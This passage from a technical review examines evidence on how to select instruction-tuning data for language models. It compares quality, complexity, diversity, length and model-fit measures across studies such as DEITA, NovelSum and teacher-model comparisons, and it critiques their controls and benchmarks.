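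Selecting by perplexity produces a model that scores 1.89 on MT-Bench, where the lowest grade is 1. The model was barely usable, probably because perplexity selects very short responses. IFD's results are harder to explain, because it does slightly better than random selection in the strong pool but very badly in the weak one. Liu and colleagues describe taking the examples with the highest complexity scores and don't mention discarding IFD values above 1. If they kept those examples, many of the responses selected from the weak pool may not have matched their instructions. Whatever the cause, a measure that works on curated data can fail badly on the data that most needs filtering.

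Selecting by ChatGPT's direct scores also did worse than random selection, with 5.61 and 4.44 for quality and 5.16 and 4.87 for complexity. These selections took the top 12% of the 50,000 examples that ChatGPT scored in each pool. For a fair comparison, the researchers ran their own scorers on the same reduced pools. Selecting by Evol Quality gave 5.85 and 5.29, and selecting by Evol Complexity gave 5.73 and 5.29. In the strong pool, the advantage over random selection disappeared. Much of the gain in the table therefore depends on having a huge pool and keeping only the top 2%.

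The number of turns in a chat could also explain the complexity result. Evol Complexity adds up the scores of all the turns, so it tends to favour chats with many turns, which are common in ShareGPT and UltraChat. MT-Bench questions have two turns, and Zhou and colleagues had already found that 30 multi-turn dialogues greatly improved LIMA's conversations. The comparison doesn't include the natural control, which is to rank chats by their number of turns.

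Before testing diversity, Liu and colleagues narrowed each pool to examples whose quality score multiplied by complexity score was roughly average, so that these properties would vary less. The diversity study therefore had its own random baseline.

| Selection method | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| Add an example only if it has a new tag | 6.10 | 4.46 |
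| Add an example only if it is not a near-copy, by embeddings | 6.17 | 4.68 |

The embedding filter gains about 0.35 in both pools, so unlike quality selection, it doesn't seem to depend on a weak pool. The control isn't perfect, because the filter considers examples from the highest score to the lowest, so its picks may come from the upper end of the narrowed range, while random picks come from all of it. Results with LLaMA embeddings were stable for similarity thresholds from 0.8 to 0.9, but results with a dedicated sentence-embedding model fell sharply as the threshold changed.

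Selecting on all three properties together gave a score of 6.46 in the strong pool, compared with 5.84 for random selection and 6.27 for complexity alone. Four researchers, colleagues of the DEITA team, also compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred DEITA's answer in 34% of cases and the random-selection model's in 23%, and called the rest ties. These results support a real but modest improvement.

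The score rose to 6.60 with 10,000 examples but eventually fell as Liu and colleagues kept adding data. About 3,000 selected examples did as well as the full pool of 300,000. They conclude that even a strong pool contains a limited amount of good data, which makes sense because their algorithm takes the best-ranked examples first. However, these results are for MT-Bench. Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance in mathematics and coding kept improving with more examples, so the best dataset size for chat may be too small for those skills.

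### Varying complexity and diversity separately

Lu and colleagues tried to isolate each property by building training sets that differ in only that property. They pooled the four datasets that DEITA later used for its strong pool, and every training set had 6,000 chats.

To test complexity, they built ten sets that each covered every tag in the pool, with averages ranging from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per chat. MT-Bench scores tended to rise with the number of tags, although the trend was hard to see between sets with similar averages. All ten sets scored higher than a random selection, which averaged about 4.5 tags per chat. That comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than the trend, because the random selection covered only 72% of the tags and so was also less diverse.

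The diversity experiment held the average at about 5 tags per chat and varied the share of all tags that the set covered. Scores rose with coverage overall but stayed roughly flat between 50% and 90%. A random draw of 6,000 chats already falls in that range, so a developer who raises coverage from 72% to 85% may see no benefit.

This design is better than simple ranking, but it doesn't control for conversation length. Lu and colleagues count tags over a whole conversation, so conversations with more turns tend to have more tags.

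The size of the effects is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues averaged three rounds of GPT-4 grading for their best LLaMA-1 model, which scored 6.44 with a standard deviation of 0.04. When Liu and colleagues repeated the method with the publicly released tagger, their model scored 6.09. The 0.35-point difference is as large as most of the gains in DEITA's strong pool. Redoing the selection and training evidently changes the score much more than grading noise does.

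### Rewriting instructions to make them harder

Complex examples in a pool also differ from simple ones in topic, source and other respects. Rewriting the same examples to be more complex removes some of these differences. In Tree-Instruct, Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 examples with GPT-4 responses and had GPT-4 add 3, 6 or 10 nodes to each instruction's semantic tree, then answer the new instruction. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on each version and measured its AlpacaEval win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

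More complex instructions usually come with more text, so they also trained a model on 4,000 of the original examples, which contain more tokens in total than any of the rewritten sets.

| Training set | Total tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original examples | 186,000 | 46.0% |
| 4,000 original examples | 757,000 | 55.9% |
| 1,000 examples, 3 nodes added | 386,000 | 59.5% |
| 1,000 examples, 6 nodes added | 547,000 | 66.4% |
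| 1,000 examples, 10 nodes added | 609,000 | 72.7% |

Training on the 1,000 most complex examples beat training on the 4,000 simple ones by 16.8 points, with about a fifth fewer tokens and the same number of steps. The total amount of training text therefore can't explain the result, but the length of each example still could. Counting both instruction and response, the average complex example was more than three times as long as the average simple one, and GPT-4 judged the answers without correction for length. A fairer control would pair the original simple instructions with responses as long as those in the rewritten set.

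Another comparison in the same paper is consistent with this worry. Sets rewritten with WizardLM's prompts, which make instructions harder without a tree, had about as many tokens as the 6-node set and scored 64.2%, only 2.2 points lower. Adding complexity also did much less for a stronger dataset. Zhao and colleagues rewrote 1,147 of the 6,206 conversations in OpenChat, a filtered version of ShareGPT, and the win rate rose only from 84.6% to 86.2%. A small effect is unsurprising, since they changed less than a fifth of the conversations.

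Coding allows a test with no LLM judge. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, developed Auto Evol-Instruct, in which one language model rewrites instructions to be harder while another looks for failures and improves the rewriting prompt. They applied it to about 20,000 examples from Code Alpaca, a set of coding instructions, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama-Python model. HumanEval scores rose from 57.9% with the original data to 64.0%, which is 10 more problems out of 164. Rewriting with prompts designed by people gave 61.0%. (The paper's text mistakenly credits the 64.0% to those prompts.)

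The rewriting changed more than complexity:

- The average number of tags per instruction, which is the paper's measure of complexity, rose from 4.06 to 5.18. Its measure of diversity, the number of unique tags per instruction in a sample of 100, rose proportionally more, from 1.95 to 3.05.
- A language model wrote new responses to the new instructions, so quality may have changed too. On GSM8K, where the original data gave 56.9%, the method reached 64.4% with GPT-3.5 doing the rewriting and 70.7% with GPT-4.
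- The number of training examples sharing an eight-gram (a run of eight words or tokens) with HumanEval rose from 22 to 63. That is a tiny part of 20,000, but the gain was only 10 problems.

This is decent evidence that training on harder coding tasks with suitable answers makes a model better at coding. It is much weaker evidence that complexity alone helps, and it doesn't show that a complexity score would find such tasks in an existing pool.

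### Picking the longest responses

Selecting by response length worked surprisingly well in DEITA's weak pool, and two papers from 2024 focused on it. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) argued that if SFT mostly teaches style, developers should choose examples with a helpful style, and that detailed responses have that style. Shen fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on subsets of Alpaca, WizardLM and Dolly. Each subset contained either the longest responses, the responses ChatGPT rated highest, equal numbers of examples from each of 100 clusters, or a random sample.

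GPT-4 compared the models' answers in both orders and counted a win only if it preferred the same answer both times. Shen's winning score is

(wins − losses) / comparisons + 1,

so 1 means the two models are even and 2 means one of them won every time. Over five combinations of dataset and budget, the longest responses scored between 1.14 and 1.46 against random selection. Quality scored between 0.98 and 1.16, and diversity between 0.89 and 1.11. The longest responses also beat quality and diversity selection in every direct comparison.

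The longest responses had their smallest lead over random selection, 1.14, on WizardLM, which is also a source for DEITA's strong pool. Shen raised the budget there to 4,200 after the 1,000 longest responses did worse than the full dataset, which makes that comparison less convincing. The pattern still agrees with DEITA's finding that length helps most when the pool is poor.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, ran a similar experiment with the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca. They compared a LLaMA-2 7B model trained on these with one trained on LIMA's hand-picked examples, and GPT-4 preferred the first in 46.3% of cases and the second in 28.3%. Most of the 1,000 examples had a ChatGPT quality rating of 3.5, below the 4.5 that AlpaGasus required, so length and the quality rating selected almost entirely different data.

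The advantage of choosing the longest responses was less consistent on MT-Bench. LLaMA-2 13B scored 5.32 when fine-tuned on them and 4.70 when fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples ChatGPT rated highest, but Mistral 7B scored 5.80 and 6.06 respectively. Choosing the longest responses also led to a slightly lower score on AlpacaEval 2.0, 4.09% against 4.32%, when both selections came from a stronger pool of 70,000 WizardLM-style examples.

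*Long Is More for Alignment* suggests that selecting for length works because long responses contain more to learn from. In support of this, *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the length of Alpaca texts and the richness of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in them. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features. The correlation is weaker support than it appears, because a longer text has more chances to activate any given feature.

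Selecting long responses also selects for a kind of task. Shen found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in 70% of the instructions behind Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses. Selecting by length may therefore help partly because it teaches open-ended writing, which is common in tests of chat models.

### Whether judges simply reward length

These gains may partly reflect LLM judges' bias towards long answers. To check, Shen told GPT-4 not to let length influence its evaluation, and its verdicts matched the earlier ones 94% of the time. This is weak evidence against bias, because the verdicts would also match if GPT-4 ignored the new instruction. Shen also read 50 of the comparisons that the long-response model had won. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 had chosen the more detailed one. In four, it had chosen a worse answer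 because it was more detailed. Whether the 33 count as bias depends on whether users want the extra detail, which Shen thought made those answers more helpful.

The tests in *Long Is More for Alignment* are stronger. The researchers prompted the Mistral 7B model trained on all of Alpaca to write several paragraphs, which brought its answers to an average of 197 tokens. The long-response model's answers averaged 184 tokens, and both judges, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, still preferred them. People also preferred the long-response model to the full-Alpaca model, with a win rate of 71.0% over 425 judgements, but those answers weren't matched for length. The researchers asked people to disregard length, which they may find as hard as language models do.

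Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid the problem. These are some of Shen's results for Alpaca, in per cent:

| Training data | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 11.5 | 45.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| Full dataset | 7.0 | 44.0 | 36.8 | 46.2 |
| Random | 12.0 | 44.8 | 35.2 | 47.9 |
| Diversity | 14.5 | 46.0 | 31.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality | 13.0 | 44.8 | 35.7 | 48.1 |
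| Longest | 14.5 | 45.7 | 41.3 | 49.9 |

Training on the longest responses gives the best average score, 2.0 points above random selection, so judge bias can't be the whole explanation. But nearly half of that lead comes from BBH, where the pretrained model already scored 39.6. Training on the long responses raised that score slightly, while the other training sets lowered it. The 2.5-point lead on GSM8K is also weak evidence. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, and in that case the lead is only five questions.

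*Long Is More for Alignment* found no such advantage over quality ratings. On similar benchmarks, fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B on either the longest responses or the highest-rated ones improved its average score by about 1 point. Neither paper's benchmarks include coding.

DEITA's results on fixed-answer tests are also weaker than its MT-Bench scores. With LLaMA-2 13B and 10,000 examples, it averaged 62.7% on four multiple-choice benchmarks, against 61.3% for random selection. All of that gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, while scores on two of the others fell. The gain was larger with LLaMA-1 (64.3% against 60.1%), but much of it came from a 13-point improvement on MMLU, where LLaMA-2 improved by only 0.1 points. The 10,000 chats are unlikely to have taught one model so much and the other so little, so the LLaMA-1 figure deserves little weight.

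Judge bias probably explains some, but not all, of the measured benefit of choosing long responses. Choosing by length is an easy way to avoid the worst examples in a weak pool, and *Select2Reason* (2025) has since applied the same rule to reasoning data. A developer who selects by length can expect a clearer improvement in chat ratings than in tests of skill.

### Repetitions on newer models

The DEITA and InsTag experiments and both 2024 studies of response length used LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 or the first Mistral 7B, models that are now mainly of historical interest. Results on newer models are more mixed.

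*CrowdSelect* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, averaging each result over three runs. DeepSeek-V3 judged answers on MT-Bench and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs. Selecting by number of tags beat random selection for all four models on both benchmarks, though by only 0.03 to 0.32 points on MT-Bench. Selecting by IFD gave all four models lower scores than random selection on MT-Bench, by up to 0.68 points, but the same data gave all four higher scores than random selection on Arena-Hard.

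Li and colleagues also introduced three measures based on how reward models score the answers of 19 language models to each instruction. One measure rates an instruction as difficult if the answers score badly on average. Fine-tuning the Llama base model on the highest-scoring examples on the three measures gave MT-Bench scores of 4.74 to 5.09, compared with 4.41 for random selection. The lowest-scoring examples gave 4.51 to 4.73, also above random selection, so the measures can't account for the whole gain. The baseline is uncertain too, because the paper labels the same 4.41 as random selection in one table and direct scoring in another.

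*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* likewise found that the best method depended on the benchmark. In its experiments, which included Llama 3.1 8B and used a selected 10% of the data, IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but did worse than DEITA on BBH.

*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), the most recent of these studies, also gives the most reason to doubt selecting on a measure. It compared the accuracy of models fine-tuned on data chosen by five measures of difficulty and found that random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Accuracy levelled off by the time the training set held half of the data, so the choice of measure could make little difference at larger budgets. The most effective method varied between datasets but not between models. If that holds more widely, developers can't rely on a ranking of measures from someone else's data, but they could compare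 measures on their own data with a small model before training a large one.

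## Studies that correlate measures with results across datasets

A correlational study tests a measure over a range of values, whereas selecting the top of a ranking tests it only at its extreme. Researchers build many datasets, calculate the measure for each, fine-tune the same pretrained model on each, and check whether datasets with higher values produce better models. This design suits diversity well because diversity is a property of a whole dataset. It also saves compute, since the same training runs can be used to test any number of measures.

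These studies often use Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the data points lie to a straight line, while Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares only the rank orders of the values. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

A high correlation between a measure and performance doesn't guarantee that selecting data by that measure will work. For example, nearest-neighbour distance might rise with performance among ordinary datasets, but a developer who maximised it could end up with corrupted text.

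### How a correlation can mislead

As in selection experiments, a measure can seem to explain results that are actually due to something that varies with it, such as response length. This problem is worst in comparisons of existing public datasets. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports more than 600 training runs on over 120 such datasets, with fixed training settings and 22 benchmarks. The comparison is fair, but the datasets differ in subject, source and size at once, so it is hard to tell which property made one better than another. Researchers have more control when they draw all their datasets from one pool.

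A few extreme datasets can also create a correlation. Suppose four datasets have values of 9, 9, 11 and 11 on some measure, and the models trained on them score 9, 11, 9 and 11. The correlation is 0. Adding a fifth dataset with 0 for both raises Pearson's correlation to 0.95 and Spearman's to 0.56, but the measure is still useless for choosing among the first four datasets.

Counting training runs can overstate the amount of evidence. Training 50 models on the same ten datasets provides only ten values of each dataset property.

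Finally, most of these studies test models straight after SFT, although developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that high scores after SFT can be a misleading guide to performance after reinforcement learning. It tests two alternative predictors, the loss on held-out examples and the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts.

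### Eleven diversity measures on 53 datasets

Yang and colleagues carried out the most thorough comparison of diversity measures for chat data. Their pool had about 396,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, and they report building 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each. Some were random draws. For others they used selection strategies that favour diversity:

- K-center-greedy repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything already selected.
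- K-means sampling divides the pool into clusters and takes equal numbers from each.
- QDIT adds whichever example most improves facility location.
- The repr filter is DEITA's diversity step, which rejects examples too similar to one already chosen.
- "Farthest" takes the examples with the greatest total distance to all others.

They also drew random samples from single sources, including the weaker Alpaca and Dolly datasets, and made deliberately repetitive datasets by repeating between 1 and 5,000 examples until each dataset had 10,000.

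They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and had GPT-4 grade the models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. They combined the benchmarks by converting each score to standard deviations above or below the average, then adding the two. To keep quality roughly constant across datasets from the main pool, they did not filter for it.

The table gives the average of the Pearson and Spearman correlations with this combined score. It also shows results from a smaller replication with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets, and it includes NovelSum, the measure that Yang and colleagues developed from the results.

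| Measure | Type | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | lexical | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D (type-token ratio fitted over several text lengths) | lexical | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Log determinant of the similarity table | distance | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Sum of cosine distances | distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score | distance | 0.78 | 0.60 |
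| Sum of Euclidean distances | distance | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Cluster inertia (spread around cluster centres) | distance | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius (average spread per embedding dimension) | distance | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Facility location | distribution | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Partition entropy | distribution | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | both | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The lexical measures failed because nearly every instruction dataset uses a wide vocabulary within each example. The good and bad datasets had almost the same values.

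Distance-based measures are higher for datasets whose examples are far apart, regardless of where in the pool the examples come from. They therefore overrated the repr filter. Its datasets had a mean cosine distance of 0.703, compared with 0.634 for random draws, but models trained on them scored 1.05, compared with 1.20 for models trained on random draws. The measures underrated QDIT and K-means, which take more examples from the crowded parts of the pool. Mean cosine distance also did not detect duplicates. A dataset of 100 examples, each repeated 100 times, had the same mean distance as a random draw.

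Distribution-based measures had the opposite weakness. They give higher values to selections that resemble the pool, so they were too low for K-center-greedy and "farthest", whose unusual examples made good training data. K-center-greedy scored 1.31, better than random selection, though its facility location value was much lower.

### Building NovelSum

NovelSum tries to account for both distance and distribution. It gives each example a novelty score and adds up the scores.

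The starting point is the sum of an example's distances to all the others in the dataset. In the earlier illustration with eight examples on a line, selection C was {0, 1, 10, 11}, so the sum for the example at 0 is 1 + 10 + 11 = 22. Its near-duplicate at 1 contributes only 1 to this sum, although it is the main reason the example at 0 adds little to the selection.

Proximity weights address this by dividing each distance by its rank, starting with 1 for the nearest neighbour. The sum becomes 1/1 + 10/2 + 11/3 = 9.7. Over whole selections, the plain sums are 92 for B = {0, 3, 10, 13} and 84 for C, a gap of 9%. The weighted sums are 44 and 37, and the gap widens to 17% because weighting increases the penalty for C's close pairs.

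A density factor then adjusts for how crowded each part of the pool is. Two coding examples may be close together in the embedding space because they share so much vocabulary, yet teach quite different things. For an example xⱼ, the factor is

σ(xⱼ) = 1 / Σ d(xⱼ, Nₖ(xⱼ)), with k running from 1 to K,

where Nₖ(xⱼ) is its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole pool. Crowded examples have small distances to their neighbours, and so a large factor. The full novelty score is

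v(xᵢ) = Σ (1 / rᵢⱼ)^α × σ(xⱼ)^β × d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over every other example xⱼ in the dataset,

where rᵢⱼ is the rank of xⱼ among the neighbours of xᵢ. Yang and colleagues set α = 1, β = 0.5 and K = 10. With β = 0.5, if a coding example's neighbours are four times closer than those of an example of small talk, distances to the coding example count twice as much.

Both parts contribute to the correlation on LLaMA, which drops from 0.97 to 0.55 without proximity weights and to 0.91 without the density factor. The correlation also depends heavily on the settings. Raising β to 1 lowers it to 0.76, which is worse than leaving density out, and raising α to 2 lowers it to 0.81. Yang and colleagues don't describe choosing α and β on separate datasets, so the measure may be partly fitted to the results it is meant to predict. The 0.90 on Qwen is therefore more trustworthy than the 0.97 on LLaMA.

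### Do the duplicated datasets drive the result?

The deliberately repetitive datasets are extreme cases that can inflate a correlation. They account for 24 of the 50 runs in the LLaMA correlations, according to the detailed results. (According to the paper, the correlations leave out three later runs, which would bring the total to 53.) Ten of the 25 Qwen runs also use repetitive datasets.

Yang and colleagues don't report the correlations without these runs, but their averages for ten kinds of dataset allow a rough check. On LLaMA, the Pearson correlation between NovelSum and performance is 0.96 across all ten kinds and 0.97 without the one repetitive kind, so the correlation isn't due only to the duplicates.

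However, the remaining list still includes the samples from Alpaca and Dolly, which scored 0.07 and −0.14, while every strategy applied to the main pool scored above 1. These samples widen the range much as the duplicates do, and they may be worse for reasons other than diversity, such as the quality of their responses. A developer usually has to choose among selections from a single pool, and only five kinds of dataset in the list are such selections: random draws, K-means, K-center-greedy, QDIT and the repr filter. For these five, the published averages give the following Pearson correlations.

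| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Sum of cosine distances | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| Vendi score | −0.13 | 0.63 |
| Facility location | 0.02 | −0.83 |

With five points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these figures is conclusive. Still, NovelSum is the only one of the four measures with a strong positive correlation on both models. Facility location correlated fairly well with performance over the full set of LLaMA runs, but here it shows no correlation on one model and a negative correlation on the other.

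Better evidence for NovelSum comes from using it to select data. Yang and colleagues built datasets by repeatedly adding the example with the highest novelty, a method they call NovelSelect. LLaMA trained on these datasets averaged 6.47 on MT-Bench over three runs, against 6.18 for random selection and 6.33 for the best alternatives. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 78.1%, against 75.5% for random selection. The datasets had a NovelSum of 0.762, well above the correlation study's maximum of 0.693, so the relationship held somewhat beyond the range of that study. However, both benchmarks use a GPT-4 judge, and neither tests much coding or mathematics.

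### A measure based on gradients

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, used a more controlled design to study mathematical reasoning. They had a single model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write 1.5 million problems with solutions, then drew subsets of fixed sizes but varying diversity. Since all the examples came from the same process, their quality should have varied less than it does between public datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the subsets and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks that the training problems had not been modeled on.

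Their own measure, G-Vendi, is a Vendi score computed from gradients instead of text embeddings. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push a model's parameters. The researchers calculated the gradients with a small model of half a billion parameters and compressed each one to 1,024 numbers. Two problems with different stories but the same solution method should have similar gradients.

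For subsets of 100,000 examples, G-Vendi had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with performance, and a Vendi score on ordinary text embeddings had a correlation of 0.75. Jung and colleagues then built two datasets of 10,000 examples each to separate the two measures, one with many kinds of reasoning but few topics and the other with the reverse. The model trained on varied reasoning reached 55% of the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool, compared with 38% for the model trained on varied topics. G-Vendi was correctly higher for the dataset with varied reasoning (63 against 52), but the embedding score was lower for it (22 against 24). The embedding score's earlier correlation with performance evidently depended on topics and reasoning varying together in the original pool.

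### Topics, tags and tokens

Diversity can also differ by level of detail, and it can be a property of the instructions or of the responses. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, compared the possibilities. They collected 117,000 prompts and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write new responses to all of them so that quality would be similar throughout. They then varied diversity at three levels:

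- At the macroscopic level, they grouped texts into about 2,000 topics and varied the number of topics.
- At the mesoscopic level, they assigned tags, much as InsTag does, and varied the number of tags.
- At the microscopic level, they varied the number of different tokens, counting only those that appeared between 10 and 500 times in the corpus. More common tokens are mostly function words and fragments, and rarer ones are often names or typing errors.

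Applying each level to instructions and to responses gave six strategies. For each strategy, the researchers typically built seven datasets at each of three sizes, ranging from the least diverse to the most diverse they could achieve. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each dataset and had an LLM judge compare the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two models did equally well. The table shows how many points the fitted line rises or falls from the least to the most diverse dataset.

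| What varies | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens of instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens of responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Token diversity in the responses had the strongest relationship with performance, and only that relationship grew stronger with dataset size. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss counts only response tokens. With 10,000 examples, though, its lead over tag diversity in the instructions is small. The scales also aren't fully comparable, because "most diverse" means the highest diversity each strategy could reach.

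Response length could also explain the upward trend, because longer responses contain more different tokens. Across all the datasets of 10,000 examples, average response length had a correlation of 0.73 with performance, higher than any of the diversity measures the researchers calculated afterwards. The next highest correlation was 0.58, for the entropy of the response tokens, which is high when a dataset uses many tokens about equally often. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the token experiment with responses all close to 500 tokens long. The upward trend remained, which is good evidence that length doesn't fully explain it.

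Another of their checks is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the relationship with performance was no longer clear when they counted whole words instead of the model's own tokens. If a varied vocabulary were what helped, counting words should work nearly as well. The LLM judge was also the model that had written the training responses, so it may have favoured models that imitated it closely. This is less of a concern because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B gave similar trends as judges on a subset of the results, and MMLU scores also rose with token diversity.

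### Which model should write the responses?

Developers now often have a language model, called the teacher, write the responses in their training data. Researchers can compare teachers unusually cleanly because the instructions can stay the same while the responses change. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 19 open models answer the same 100,000 instructions. They then fine-tuned each of five small base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers. They measured performance as the average of the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard.

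Larger teachers were not reliably better. Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version for almost all the base models. In a separate comparison of seven teachers, GPT-4 came last with a score of 5.7, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 16.2. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's shorter answers put it at a disadvantage with the judges. They describe the failure of larger teachers as universal, but their results include exceptions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, for example, the larger Gemma was the better teacher, by 25.0 to 24.0.

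The researchers then asked which measures could have predicted the ranking of the teachers without any fine-tuning. These are the Spearman correlations, averaged over the five base models:

| Measure of the responses | Average ρ |
|---|---|
| Perplexity, from GPT-2 | 0.11 |
| Perplexity, from the base model | 0.43 |
| Reward, from ArmoRM 8B | 0.57 |
| Length | 0.59 |
| IFD, from GPT-2 | 0.76 |
| Reward, from Skywork 8B | 0.80 |
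| IFD, from the base model | 0.84 |
| Reward, from Skywork 27B | 0.87 |
| Compatibility-adjusted reward | 0.89 |

The weakest reward model does no better than counting tokens, while the best is nearly as good as any measure in the table. IFD, a perplexity-based measure, also does much better than it did when developers used it to pick examples from a pool. The instructions here are fixed, so IFD can't select odd ones, and averaging over 100,000 responses removes much of the noise.

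Compatibility-adjusted reward is the researchers' own proposal. They argue that a response can be too unlike what the base model already produces, as a university textbook would be for a primary school pupil. The measure divides a teacher's average reward r by a penalty based on L, the base model's average loss on its responses:

CAR = r / (1 + βL), with β = 3.

Suppose teacher A has a reward of 12 and a loss of 1.0, and teacher B has a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.7. Their adjusted rewards are 12/4 = 3.0 and 10/3.1 = 3.2, so B ranks higher.

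The evidence for this adjustment is weak. It raises the average correlation only from 0.87 to 0.89, and with the smaller Skywork reward model it lowers the average slightly, from 0.804 to 0.798. The formula is also flawed because its rankings depend on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. If every reward were 5 points lower, the adjusted rewards in the example would be 7/4 = 1.75 and 5/3.1 = 1.61, and A would rank higher. Xu and colleagues showed convincingly that a teacher's size and benchmark scores are poor guides, but not that compatibility explains why.

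### Fitting data to the model

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) tests compatibility more directly. Its method, GRAPE, takes several candidate responses to each instruction and keeps the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. Scoring each candidate takes one pass through the model. In the paper's experiments, training on low-probability responses to the same instructions made models worse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across teachers because the researchers chose the responses by fit and held the instructions constant.

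In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, using ten datasets for chat, coding, mathematics and older language tasks. Most runs used 1,000 examples. The lower a dataset's perplexity for the base model, the more the model's benchmark scores tended to improve. Average length had only a modest relationship with improvement, and similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark had almost none (a correlation of 0.11, which was not statistically significant).

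This result is less certain than the number of models makes it look, because there were only ten datasets. Three of the ten were parts of FLAN, which made models worse at most tasks. FLAN's answers are often only a word or two long, and short answers tend to have high perplexity. The result may therefore show little more than that FLAN is poor training data for a modern chat model. Harada and colleagues also found that the benefit of a dataset varied a lot between base models, which is a reason not to rely on a ranking made with a different base model.

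Still, the finding agrees with DEITA's experiments, in which selecting the examples with the highest perplexity gave barely usable models. But in their study of teachers, Xu and colleagues treat perplexity as a measure of difficulty, where higher is supposed to be better, so their positive correlation of 0.43 seems to mean that good teachers wrote slightly less predictable responses. Low perplexity is probably useful for avoiding data that suits the model badly and for choosing between responses of similar quality, but selecting for it alone would favour bland, repetitive text.

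### Response ratio

Unlike most of the studies above, Necula and colleagues held the amount of text constant, not the number of examples. They scored every example in a dataset on one measure, sorted the examples by score, split the list into thirds with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each third. If a measure is useful, the top third should produce the best model.

They tested four measures:

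- Length is the number of tokens in the prompt and response together.
- Response ratio is the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.
- Semantic density is higher when the response uses rarer tokens.
- Alignment is the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the response, according to a small embedding model.

The experiment took 48 training runs, covering two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN) and three thirds for each measure. The researchers measured each model's perplexity on held-out examples 12 times during training, and each time had Claude Sonnet 5 grade its answers to 100 of those examples.

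Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. The third of the data with the highest ratio led to clearly lower perplexity, and its judge scores were towards the high end in all four combinations of model and dataset. But the judge scores are weak evidence because the confidence intervals for the thirds overlapped heavily.

Alignment gave less consistent results. The top third of examples by alignment did well on Natural Instructions, but the middle third did best on FLAN. This may be because 49% of high-ratio examples were in the top third on Natural Instructions, while on FLAN 49% were in the middle third and only 20% in the top third.

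To test this explanation, Necula and colleagues removed the third of FLAN with the highest response ratios, sorted the rest by alignment and trained new models. The middle third lost its advantage. When they instead removed the examples with the highest alignment and sorted the rest by response ratio, the results hardly changed. Part of alignment's apparent benefit therefore came from response ratio, but response ratio's effect did not depend on alignment. The explanation doesn't work for semantic density. More than half of FLAN's high-ratio examples were in the top third by semantic density, yet that third did not produce the lowest perplexity.

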